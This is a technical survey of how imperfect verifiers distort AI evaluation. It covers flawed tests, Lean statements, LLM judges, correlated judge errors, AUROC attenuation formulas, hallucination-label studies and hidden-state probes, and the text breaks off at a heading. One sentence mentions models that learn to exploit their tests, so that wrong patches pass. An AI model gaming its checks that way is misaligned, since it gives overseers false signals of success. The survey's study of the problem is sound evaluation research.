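A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so a program that is wrong on other inputs can pass. In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold and measured the change in pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts passes. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, pass@k dropped by up to 19.3–28.9%. HumanEval is now an old and easy benchmark, but any suite that tests only part of what the task requires can also accept incorrect programs.

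Tests added to a benchmark may also be wrong. C. Zhang (2026) compared the original tests of MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, with an extended version. The original tests accepted 15.30% of the samples that the extended ones rejected. On inspection, only about half of these accepted samples were wrong, so treating the extended tests as ground truth would have roughly doubled the count of false positives.

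The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human annotators screened for quality, also have gaps. Rajan (2026) built an automated attacker that searches for incorrect patches that the tests accept. Gupta and Joshi report that it found one on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and on 18.4% with a single try. These figures measure how many tasks have a gap that a deliberate search can find. Ordinary attempts presumably produce incorrect patches that pass much less often, though a model that has learned to exploit its tests (discussed in a later section) may do so more often.

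Tests can also reject correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the issue report never mentions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests with this flaw. The share among all 500 tasks is probably lower, because OpenAI audited tasks that models often failed, but it is at least 16% even if none of the other 362 tasks are flawed in this way.

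Adding tests to catch wrong patches can make a verifier reject correct ones. When language models wrote new tests to repair the tasks that Rajan's attacker had broken, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected even the reference patch. Tests also can't establish whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch. A patch that passes every test may still duplicate existing code or ignore the project's conventions, and finding these problems takes human review.

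### Proof checkers

Lean's kernel checks the proof but not whether the formal statement matches the original problem, so audits in this area look at the statements. Suppose the task is to prove that an equation has exactly two solutions, but the formal version requires only a proof that it has at least two. The kernel then correctly accepts an attempt that exhibits two solutions, even though it doesn't rule out a third, which is the harder part of the task. If the formal version mistakenly requires three solutions, every attempt fails, including those with a perfect argument for two.

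Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks over five Lean benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi report that these checks produced 4,833 findings. These include vacuous statements, which hold trivially, and loopholes in the surrounding software, both of which inflate scores. They also include statements that are impossible to prove, which lower scores.

The 4,833 findings suggest that faulty statements are common enough to matter, but they don't establish what share of Lean verdicts is wrong. One statement may account for several findings. Only 398 of the findings (8%) are backed by mechanical proof, and some of the rest may be harmless.

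Translation errors probably matter more when a model does the translating. *JURY-RL* (Chen et al., 2026) automatically translates answers to ordinary maths problems into formal statements, which a prover then tries to prove. Gupta and Joshi report that this pipeline has a precision of 84.5%, which means roughly one in six accepted answers was wrong despite having a formal proof.

### Model judges

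Cai and colleagues compared a rule-based checker with a model judge on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to the 500 maths problems in MATH-500. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi quote these counts as 10.4%, 16.2% and 33.6% without saying that the denominator is all 500 answers, so a reader could easily take the last figure to mean that the judge accepted a third of the wrong answers.

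The true figure is higher. If there was one answer per problem, at least 168 answers were wrong, because the judge wrongly accepted that many, and at least 81 were right. Between 168 and 419 answers were therefore wrong, and the judge accepted at least 40% of them, possibly all. At most 332 answers were right, so the rules rejected at least 16% of the correct ones.

Other evidence that Gupta and Joshi collect also suggests that verifiers accept too many incorrect responses. Some judges even accept empty answers. S. Liu and colleagues (2025) compared verifiers and found that when the verifiers disagreed about a response, the response was usually incorrect. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) tested a weak judge that graded answers against rubrics. It had 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives on medical questions, and 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives on science questions.

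One clear exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score maths solutions. In a test by El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), it accepted only 2.0% of the incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. However, the researchers produced the incorrect responses by artificial corruption, and such errors may be easier to spot than a model's own.

Huang and colleagues found another exception when they gave several judges the reference answer and asked them to reconsider responses that a rule-based checker had rejected. Qwen2.5-7B, without special training, had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.51. Since about 17% of these responses were correct, its false positive rate was only around 2%, but it missed about half of the correct answers. The best judge trained for verification had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86.

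The reference answer may explain much of the difference. Cai and colleagues' judge seems to have had no reference answer, whereas a judge that has one can reject any answer it fails to match to the reference. If that is right, the claim that model judges over-accept is too broad, and a study that uses a judge needs to report what the judge was given.

Judges also do worse on harder or less structured material. Yan and colleagues (2026) found that general language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost 8. Yu and colleagues (2025) compared verifiers with human labels on general questions outside mathematics and found an AUROC of 0.69 for a model verifier and 0.61 for a rule-based one. Neither is far above chance, which is 0.5, so a probe trained on either verifier's verdicts would learn from very noisy labels.

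Auditors can check code more reliably because they can run it. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) collected 1,951 samples of real code for *DELULU*, each with a gap in the middle and two ways of filling it. One was the original code, and the other was a version in which Claude Sonnet had replaced a single element, such as a method name, with something plausible that does not exist. The researchers kept a sample only if the original ran without errors and the altered version produced the expected error. Three human experts then reviewed the samples.

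Eight OpenAI and Anthropic models, acting as judges, had to accept the original version of each sample and reject the altered one. They judged both versions correctly on 52.3% to 92.1% of samples, compared with 25% for guessing at random on each version. The best judge, Claude 4.5 Opus, got only 83.4% right when the invented element was an import.

These are not typical error rates, because Erfanian and colleagues deliberately kept samples that an earlier panel of judges got wrong. The scores also don't show whether the judges accepted too much or rejected too much, since a judge that accepts everything and one that rejects everything would both score zero. The ground truth is only whether the code runs without an error, so a judge gets no credit for noticing when code runs but does the wrong thing.

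### Errors that judges share

A common response to unreliable judges is to take a majority vote, but this helps less than it could because judges' errors are correlated. If nine judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority verdict would be right 98% of the time. Gupta and Joshi report that Kohli (2026) found nine frontier judges to be equivalent to only about two independent votes. By the formula used above for repeated attempts, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' errors.

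Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panel and a panel of independent voters. J. Zhao and colleagues (2026) had more success with a method that models the judges' shared biases. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks they tried. It is not clear which result is more typical. The judges' errors are probably correlated because frontier models learn from similar text by similar methods, so most of them accept the same wrong solution.

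Shared errors also weaken audits. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the rubric judge against the verdicts of a panel of frontier models. If the panel and the judge both accept the same wrong answer, the audit counts the judge's verdict as correct. The false positive rates of 10.3% and 19.8% may therefore be too low, and adding similar models to the panel would not necessarily correct them. An auditor would learn more from fewer cases checked by people, by running code, or by some other method that fails for different reasons.

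### What decides the direction of error

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends toward false positives or false negatives depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its family. Their examples fit this reasonably well. Comparing an answer with one stored form tends to produce false negatives, because a correct answer can be written in many ways and a wrong one rarely matches by accident. Checking only some of the conditions for success tends to produce false positives, because a failed attempt may still meet those conditions.

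Both tendencies occur among test suites and among rule-based programs. Test suites often accept too much, but the repair tests that language models wrote for Rajan's study rejected too much, probably because they required details that a correct patch need not have. Rule-based programs usually reject too much, but Gupta and Joshi describe one for logic puzzles that accepts too much, because it checks the labels that a model predicts and not the rule that the model was supposed to discover. Readers therefore can't infer which errors a study's labels contain just from knowing that it used "a rule-based verifier".

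### Why a rate does not carry over to another model

A verifier's error rate also depends on which model's attempts it is grading. Huang and colleagues ran the same checker on responses from several models and found that its recall fell as the models got stronger. Recall averaged 0.92 for the reasoning models, well below its level for weaker ones. They attribute the drop to stronger models solving problems that have more complicated answers, which the checker's rules handle badly.

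A judge without a reference can get worse in the other direction, by accepting more wrong answers. Y. Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured such a judge's true negative rate, the share of failed attempts it rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, the rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing the answers got stronger, so the judge went from accepting about a third of the wrong answers to accepting more than four-fifths. A plausible reason is that a strong model's wrong answers are fluent and consistent, with errors that are harder for the judge to find than a weak model's obvious mistakes.

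The same judge rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. This alone can change the overall rate. Suppose one model gets 90% of its successes on the easy quarter and 10% on the hard one. Its false negative rate would be

$$0.9 \times 0.6\% + 0.1 \times 49.0\% \approx 5.4\%$$

The rate would be 24.8% for a stronger model with half of its successes on each, even though the judge treats each quarter as before.

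Training can cause a similar shift within a single model. In the rubric study by Mahmoud and colleagues, a weak medical judge gave a model credit for more criteria as training went on, and the share of this new credit that was wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Gupta and Joshi treat this drift as only a hypothesis for verifiers that have a reference answer, since few researchers have measured it during training. Huang and colleagues' comparison suggests that it is at least likely for answer checkers, because training that makes a model stronger should also move its answers towards forms that their rules reject.

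Verifier errors can complicate comparisons between models. If a probe predicts the same verifier's verdicts better for a small model than for a large one, the small model's hidden states may be more informative, or its labels may contain fewer mistakes.

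## What label errors do to a measured result

When a verifier mislabels some attempts, a probe's AUROC against the verdicts no longer equals its AUROC against true success. If the errors are unrelated to what the probe detects, the measured AUROC moves towards 0.5 by a predictable amount. If they are related, it can rise or fall, and a probe that carries no information about true success can appear to predict it.

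### Errors unrelated to the probe's score

Let $a$ be the share of accepted attempts that really failed, and $b$ the share of rejected attempts that really succeeded. For the example verifier at the start of the previous section, $a$ is 3.6% and $b$ is 13.6%. Let $A$ be the probe's true AUROC.

The measured AUROC compares a random accepted attempt with a random rejected one. Because the verifier makes mistakes, each attempt may have actually succeeded or failed, so there are four possible combinations.

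| Accepted attempt | Rejected attempt | Share of pairs | Chance that the accepted one scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| success | failure | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $A$ |
| success | success | $(1-a)b$ | 0.5 |
| failure | failure | $a(1-b)$ | 0.5 |
| failure | success | $ab$ | $1-A$ |

The two values of 0.5 depend on the assumption that the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's score once the true outcome is fixed. If two real successes get different verdicts, each is then equally likely to have the higher score. In the last row both verdicts are wrong, so a good probe ranks the pair in the opposite order to the verdicts.

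Multiplying the last two columns and adding the rows gives

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-a)(1-b)A + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-a)b + a(1-b)\big] + ab(1-A)$$

which simplifies to $(1-a-b)A + (a+b)/2$. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides leaves

$$A_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (1-a-b)(A - 0.5)$$

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues gave this relation in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015).

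The values of $a$ and $b$ depend on the base rate of success as well as the verifier's two error rates. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of failures and rejects 10% of successes. If 500 of 1,000 attempts succeed, it accepts 450 successes and 25 failures, so about 5% of its passes are wrong. If only 100 succeed, it accepts 90 successes and 45 failures, so a third of its passes are wrong.

| Base rate of success | $a$ | $b$ | $1-a-b$ | A true AUROC of 0.90 reads | A perfect probe reads |
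|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33.3% | 1.2% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.6% | 48.6% | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The probe is equally good in every row. At a base rate of 10%, there are so many failures that wrongly accepting even a small fraction of them makes up a large share of the passes. At 90%, false negatives are the main problem, because nearly half of the rejected attempts were correct. A researcher who tested three models of increasing strength on the same tasks could therefore wrongly conclude that their hidden states became more informative and then less so, when only the base rate had changed.

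Comparisons between probes scored on the same attempts and verdicts are safer. Every score's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so the order of the probes does not change as long as $a + b$ is below 1. But the gaps between their scores also shrink, which makes them harder to tell from sampling noise.

A probe that clearly exceeds the ceiling in the table's last column is probably detecting some of the verifier's mistakes, unless the estimates of $a$ and $b$ are wrong. Below the ceiling, a researcher with audited values of $a$ and $b$ can invert the formula to recover a true 0.90 from a measured 0.76, but only if the assumption about unrelated errors holds.

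### Correcting a measured success rate

Label errors also distort the success rate itself. Gupta and Joshi express the expected verdict on an attempt in terms of its true outcome. Averaged over all attempts, their expression becomes

$$m = f + (1 - f - n)\,s$$

where $s$ is the true success rate, $m$ is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, and $f$ and $n$ are its false positive and false negative rates. Solving for $s$ gives the correction

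$$s = \frac{m - f}{1 - f - n}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

With the verifier from the example, an accepted share of 13.5% corresponds to a true success rate of (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 10%, so the uncorrected figure is too high by about a third. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is $f/(f+n)$, which is one in three here. At higher true rates, the verifier understates success. It also narrows the gap between models. True rates of 50% and 60% would be measured as 47.5% and 56%.

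This correction depends heavily on $f$ when success is rare. If the verifier really accepts 8% of failures, the same 13.5% corresponds to a true rate of 6.7%. An audit on another model's outputs, or on easier tasks, could easily misestimate $f$ by that much.

The same quantities give the factor in the AUROC formula:

$$1-a-b = (1-f-n)\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m(1-m)}$$

At a base rate of 10%, this is 0.85 × 0.09 / 0.117, or about 0.66, as in the table. A reader who knows a verifier's false positive and false negative rates can estimate how much label errors have shrunk a published AUROC, if the paper reports how many attempts passed.

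### Errors that the probe can detect

Gupta and Joshi call an error *random* if, given the true outcome, it does not depend on the task or the response, and *systematic* if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format. The AUROC formula can still hold when errors are systematic, but only if that property is unrelated to the probe's score.

A hypothetical checker is perfect except that it rejects every answer written as a decimal. It grades 50 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, and 10 answers in each group are decimals.

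| | Decimals | Other forms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10, all rejected | 40, all accepted |
| Wrong | 10, all rejected | 40, all rejected |

One probe reads only the format, giving decimals a score of 0 and everything else a score of 1. Its true AUROC is 0.5, because decimals are equally common among correct and wrong answers. Against the verdicts it does better. All 40 accepted answers score 1. Of the 60 rejected answers, 20 are decimals and score lower, while the other 40 tie. The measured AUROC is

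$$\frac{20 + 0.5 \times 40}{60} \approx 0.667$$

Here $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 10/60, so the formula would have left the probe at 0.5. The formula does not apply because the correct answers that the checker rejects are exactly the correct answers that the probe scores low.

The checker's errors can also rank probes in the wrong order. A probe that identifies correct answers perfectly gets an AUROC of 0.917 on the checker's verdicts, because it gives the 10 correct decimals that the checker rejects the same score as the accepted answers. A second probe, which responds only to correct answers that aren't decimals, has a true AUROC of 0.90 but gets 1.00 on the verdicts. Training on these verdicts favours the second probe.

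Dropping all the decimals would fix this example, because the format probe would then tie on every pair. In practice, a researcher may not know whether the errors come from notation, length or task difficulty. The judge in the previous section rejected far more correct responses to hard problems than to easy ones. Its labels would favour any probe that detects difficulty, even among attempts that all succeeded.

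Systematic errors can also lower a score. If a model tends to write decimals when it works out an answer carefully, a probe that detects careful work gives high scores to answers that the checker rejects. Its measured AUROC could then fall further than the formula predicts.

### Word-overlap labels and judge labels

Hallucination detection allows a direct test of how label errors affect a measured result, because many detectors need no training on labels. A detector scores each answer by how likely it is to be a *hallucination*, which here means a fluent answer that is factually wrong. Researchers can compute these scores once and then change only the labels.

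Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, did this with six detectors, two open models (Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and three sets of questions. They labelled each answer twice, once with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference that was common in earlier work, and once with GPT-4o-mini, which classified the answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They counted refusals as hallucinations.

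ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the reference and the answer, even if other words come between them. If that sequence has $L$ words, the reference has $r$ and the answer has $w$, the score is $2L/(r+w)$. Janiak and colleagues followed the common practice of treating an answer as correct if it scores at least 0.3.

Suppose a question asks who was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes, and the reference answer is "Marie Curie". The answer "That was the physicist and chemist Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw" has 13 words and scores 4/15, or 0.27, so it counts as a hallucination. "Pierre Curie" scores 2/4, or 0.5, and counts as correct. With a two-word reference, no answer of 12 words or more can pass, even a correct one.

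The table gives the AUROC of each detector for Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of 3,610 questions from Google searches. The last column is the amount by which the AUROC exceeds 0.5 with judge labels, as a share of the amount by which it exceeds 0.5 with ROUGE labels.

| Detector | What it measures | ROUGE labels | Judge labels | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | effective dimensions of the hidden states | 0.925 | 0.678 | 42% |
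| Eigenscore | consistency of hidden states across ten sampled answers | 0.873 | 0.669 | 45% |
| Perplexity | how improbable the model found its answer | 0.852 | 0.584 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning | 0.836 | 0.729 | 68% |
| Length-normalised entropy | uncertainty per token over sampled answers | 0.718 | 0.645 | 67% |
| LogDet | spread of the hidden states in one answer | 0.628 | 0.508 | 6% |

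If ROUGE labels were the judge's labels with random errors added, every detector would score lower against ROUGE, but 28 of the 36 scores across both models and all three datasets were higher. If instead the judge made more random errors than ROUGE, the share remaining should be about the same for every detector, because the formula multiplies all scores on the same answers by the same factor. LogDet's 6% is imprecise because it started close to chance, but the difference between perplexity and semantic entropy is too large to dismiss as imprecision. Semantic entropy also rises from fourth place to first, and random errors would not reorder the detectors. At least one of the two label sources must therefore have errors related to the detectors' scores.

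Janiak and colleagues report a 45.9% fall in perplexity's score, but they divide the difference by the lower score. The drop from 0.852 to 0.584 is 31% of the original score. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the score falls from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

Most of the evidence suggests that answer length is the cause. ROUGE consistently marked answers of more than 100 tokens as hallucinations, whether or not they were right. The two detectors that scored highest against ROUGE in the table also correlate strongly with answer length (for Mistral, 0.89 for Eigenscore and 0.80 for eRank). Both detectors read hidden states, so a study with only ROUGE labels could have reported that hidden states predict factual errors very well, when the detectors were partly predicting answer length.

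Janiak and colleagues also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no new facts. On NQ-Open, the measured AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. In another experiment, they put five example answers in the prompt, which encourages the expected short format. For Llama, the gap between eRank's two scores shrank from 0.127 to 0.029. A formatting problem would produce this result, but perplexity's score for Mistral still dropped from 0.806 to 0.645.

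Label errors explain only part of the length signal. When the judge supplied the labels and the prompt included example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.747 and 0.694 for Eigenscore. Answers the judge marks wrong tend to be longer, so length gives a detector some legitimate information without access to hidden states, though much less than ROUGE labels suggest.

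Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, and the judge's agreement with them was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so it is good evidence that the judge is more accurate than ROUGE, but it gives a poor estimate of how often either is wrong overall. Even in this sample, the people overruled about a quarter of the judge's hallucination labels. The lower scores in the table are therefore probably closer to the truth, but they still contain some error.

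### One judge, two definitions of a wrong answer

Rewording a judge's instructions can change its labels as much as switching to a different judge. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compared automatic labels with human ones on 900 answers from three open models to the same 300 questions. Their human annotator marked an answer as a hallucination only if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific false detail. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3% of them (kappa 0.81).

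Under one prompt, the judge had to mark any claim that the reference did not support, a criterion Valjakka and colleagues call *faithfulness*. By this criterion, the sentence about Marie Curie is a hallucination because the reference does not mention Warsaw. Under another prompt, the judge had to assess *factual correctness*, with an explicit instruction that a true detail missing from the reference is not a hallucination. The table gives GPT-5-mini's results with each prompt. The last two columns are calculated from the counts using the attenuation formula.

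| Prompt | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | $a$ | $b$ | Measured success rate | A true AUROC of 0.90 would read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 266 of 499 | 13 of 401 | 5% | 41% | 27% | 0.72 |
| Factual correctness | 56 of 499 | 60 of 401 | 12% | 14% | 56% | 0.80 |

The human labels give the models a success rate of 55%. The faithfulness prompt gives half that rate. The factual-correctness prompt gives almost exactly the same rate as the human labels, but only because its 56 false negatives and 60 false positives nearly cancel. These errors do not cancel in an AUROC, because both kinds move the score towards 0.5. A success rate that matches human judgment is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are accurate.

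The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and more structured, so its advantage might have come from the extra guidance. Valjakka and colleagues tested this by writing a structured faithfulness prompt and a short factual-correctness prompt. The structured faithfulness prompt did worse than the original, rejecting 317 correct answers, while the short factual-correctness prompt rejected only 60. The definition of a hallucination mattered much more than the format of the instructions.

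A stronger judge would not necessarily avoid the problem. Given the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers. That left only three passes among 300 attempts, so an AUROC computed from those labels would mean little. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 28 of the same 147. The two judges seem to have interpreted the instruction differently, and GPT-5.4 arguably followed it more literally.

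The 0.72 and 0.80 in the table were calculated on the assumption that the judge's errors are unrelated to the detector's score. That assumption fails for detectors that track length. With the factual-correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. All seven judges disagreed more as answers got longer. Some of this increase may come from the annotator making more mistakes on long answers, although the second annotator's agreement dropped less than the judges' did on the longest ones.

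The faithfulness prompt also rejects correct answers more often when they contain additional details. When Valjakka and colleagues removed these details, the share of correct answers that the prompt rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The prompt therefore favours detectors that give long answers a high hallucination score, as ROUGE does. The same bias might explain some of the success of answer length under GPT-4o-mini's labels, since that judge also compared answers with short references. Scoring the detectors against human labels would show how much it explains.

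These results also suggest that researchers had been setting the ROUGE threshold far too high. Valjakka and colleagues found the best agreement with human labels at thresholds between 0.03 and 0.07, whereas the detector studies they reviewed used 0.3 or 0.5. However, lowering the threshold did not make ROUGE accurate. At the best threshold for Mistral's answers, it accepted 83 wrong answers and rejected six correct ones, whereas at the higher thresholds most of its errors had been rejections of correct answers.

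### Labels made by a model similar to the detector

Factors other than length can also affect both a verifier's errors and a predictor's scores. For example, if the verifier and predictor both use language models with similar instructions, they may score the same answers incorrectly.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested the effect of label errors on questions that come with a document containing the relevant information. A hallucination here is a claim that the document contradicts or does not support, so faithfulness to the document is the right criterion. Up to six people labelled each sentence. Chen and colleagues then made several faulty versions of the test labels and measured how well the same detectors appeared to perform on each.

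One version flipped 15% of the labels at random. Another used the disagreements of selected annotators, replacing the final label wherever those annotators had chosen differently, again up to 15%. A third used labels from a language model. The table gives the accuracy of each detector, along with the accuracy that random flips should produce. For equal error rates in both directions, accuracy follows the same pattern as AUROC:

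$$\text{measured accuracy} - 0.5 = (1 - 2 \times 0.15)(\text{true accuracy} - 0.5)$$

| Detector | Human labels | Random flips, predicted | Random flips, measured | Dissenting annotators | Model-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.749 | 0.674 | 0.664 | 0.724 | none given |
| Judge with three examples | 0.738 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.716 | 0.930 |
| Judge with optimised prompt | 0.718 | 0.653 | 0.648 | 0.699 | 0.913 |
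| SelfCheckGPT | 0.757 | 0.680 | 0.578 | 0.710 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.659 | 0.605 | 0.716 | 0.685 |

The three judges come within about a point of the prediction for random flips. SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against other sampled answers, and the fine-tuned model fall well below it. These are the only two detectors that produce a score and need a cut-off. Chen and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximise F1, which combines precision and recall. If they chose it again for each set of labels, the flips would have changed these two detectors' decisions as well as the labels, which would explain the extra drop.

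Disagreements between annotators lowered measured accuracy less than random flips did, even though both versions were meant to contain 15% wrong labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that people disagree mostly about hard cases, where the detectors are also unreliable. Flipping a label makes a right prediction look wrong and a wrong one look right, so if a detector is right on a share $q$ of the flipped cases, its measured accuracy drops by $0.15(2q-1)$. The judge's drop of 2.5 points supports their explanation, because it implies that the judge was right on about 58% of these cases, compared with 75% overall. When Chen and colleagues instead replaced individual labels with dissenting ones at random, the five detectors lost between 4 and 7 points. Both results contradict the assumption that label errors are unrelated to detector errors, but in these cases measured accuracy stays closer to true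 accuracy than the formula for unrelated errors would suggest.

The model-made labels produce by far the largest distortion. The judge with three examples appears 93.0% accurate against them, but its true accuracy is 73.8%. Chen and colleagues describe every noise level as 15%, but also report that these labels are 74.9% accurate, so about a quarter are wrong. Random errors at that rate would have lowered the judge's measured accuracy to about 62%.

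That 74.9% is also the accuracy of the plain judge, which has no score in the last column, so the labels appear to be the plain judge's verdicts. Adding three examples to its prompt creates a detector that gives nearly the same verdicts, including many of the same wrong ones. The 93.0% therefore mostly measures how similar the two prompts are. SelfCheckGPT is the most accurate detector on human labels, but on these labels it scores 18 points below the judge with three examples.

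This is an extreme case, since few studies would label their data with almost the same system they are testing, but milder versions are harder to avoid. SelfCheckGPT works differently from a judge, yet its accuracy barely fell on the model-made labels, where random errors would have lowered it by about 13 points. The version in the table uses the same model as the judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5. A probe on a model's hidden states could benefit in a similar way if that model and the judge tend to treat the same wrong answers as correct.

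In this study, errors in training labels mattered less than errors in test labels. Chen and colleagues retrained the detectors on faulty labels and tested them on human labels. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on the kind of error, and the F1 of the judges that used only a few labelled examples changed by less than 0.02. Testing on model-made labels, by contrast, had raised the F1 of the judge with three examples from 0.692 to 0.929. Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that errors tied to particular answers do significant harm, unlike random ones, but their results show no clear difference between the two kinds when the errors are in training labels.

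## Studies that predict verdicts from hidden states

Researchers have trained probes on hidden states from before an answer begins, from partway through the reasoning, and from long programming runs. Most of these probes predict verdicts better than chance on new problems. Nearly all of the published scores are *pooled* AUROCs, which compare successes and failures across different problems. A probe can get a high pooled AUROC just by separating easy problems from hard ones, so interpreting a score requires knowing which simpler predictors the study compared its probe with.

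### Before the answer begins

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer short questions correctly. The models generated their answers without random sampling, and the researchers labeled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer.

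Their probe is simpler than logistic regression. They average the hidden states for questions that the model got right ($\mu_1$) and for those it got wrong ($\mu_0$), and score a new state $h$ by its position along the line between the two averages:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu) \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad \mu = \frac{\mu_1 + \mu_0}{2}$$

If $\mu_1 = (3, 1)$ and $\mu_0 = (1, 1)$, then $w = (2, 0)$ and the state $(2.5, 4)$ scores 0.5. The state's second number does not affect the score because its average is the same for right and wrong answers.

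The researchers chose the layer using 10,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and trained the probe on other TriviaQA questions. They compared the probe with a text classifier and with the model's own stated confidence, from 0 to 100%. The classifier received only a numerical summary of the question's text, computed by an unrelated OpenAI model. It is a *task-only baseline* because it has no information about the attempt or the model making it, apart from the labels it was trained on. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models, with the probe and the text classifier trained only on TriviaQA.

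| Test questions | Probe | Question text | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

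On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. These results alone give little reason to think that hidden states add anything to the wording of the question. The evidence that they do comes from the next four rows, where the probe usually beats the text classifier, often by a lot. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's own ability that the question's text does not. That seems likely, although part of the gap could come from the choice of classifier, because a difference of averages is less prone to overfitting TriviaQA than logistic regression is.

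The probe may be measuring how familiar the person in the question is to the model. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Wrong answers with high scores were often near misses about other famous people, such as 1892 instead of 1882 for A. A. Milne. Some models also replied "I don't know", which counted as wrong. These questions had the lowest scores, so part of the AUROC for those models comes from predicting that the model will decline to answer.

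The near-chance result in the GSM8K row doesn't show that success at maths is unpredictable in advance. The probe was trained on trivia, and the models solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the problems, probably because the prompt led them to answer without written reasoning.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether models would solve maths problems when allowed to reason. They used the hidden state at one of the last few tokens of the prompt, and chose the token and layer on validation data. In one version of the label, a problem counted as solved if the most common of five answers matched the reference. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.85 on MATH and 0.78 on GSM8K.

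The strongest text baseline was TF-IDF, which represents a problem by its words and gives more weight to words that are rare in other problems. It scored 0.76 on MATH and 0.57 on GSM8K. The probes' lead over TF-IDF was smaller on MATH, probably because that benchmark mixes topics such as geometry and algebra, and a problem's vocabulary reveals its topic. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the label was whether any of five programs passed the tests. Across models, AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.91 for the probes and from 0.64 to 0.86 for the TF-IDF baselines.

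Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether the hidden states better encode difficulty for humans or for the model itself. They used problems from the AMC, a school maths competition, where students' results measure human difficulty. The probes predicted human difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 (1 would be a perfect ordering), but the correlation for the model's own success rate was only 0.40 to 0.64. Noise in the labels accounts for some of this gap. For GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model in the study, each success rate came from only five attempts, so it could take only six values.

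The probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's successes better than human difficulty did, so they detect something other than what makes a problem hard for students. This signal may not be specific to GPT-OSS-20B, because other language models may fail on the same problems. Comparing the probes' predictions with those based on another model's success rate would help to settle this.

### Whether longer reasoning hides the outcome

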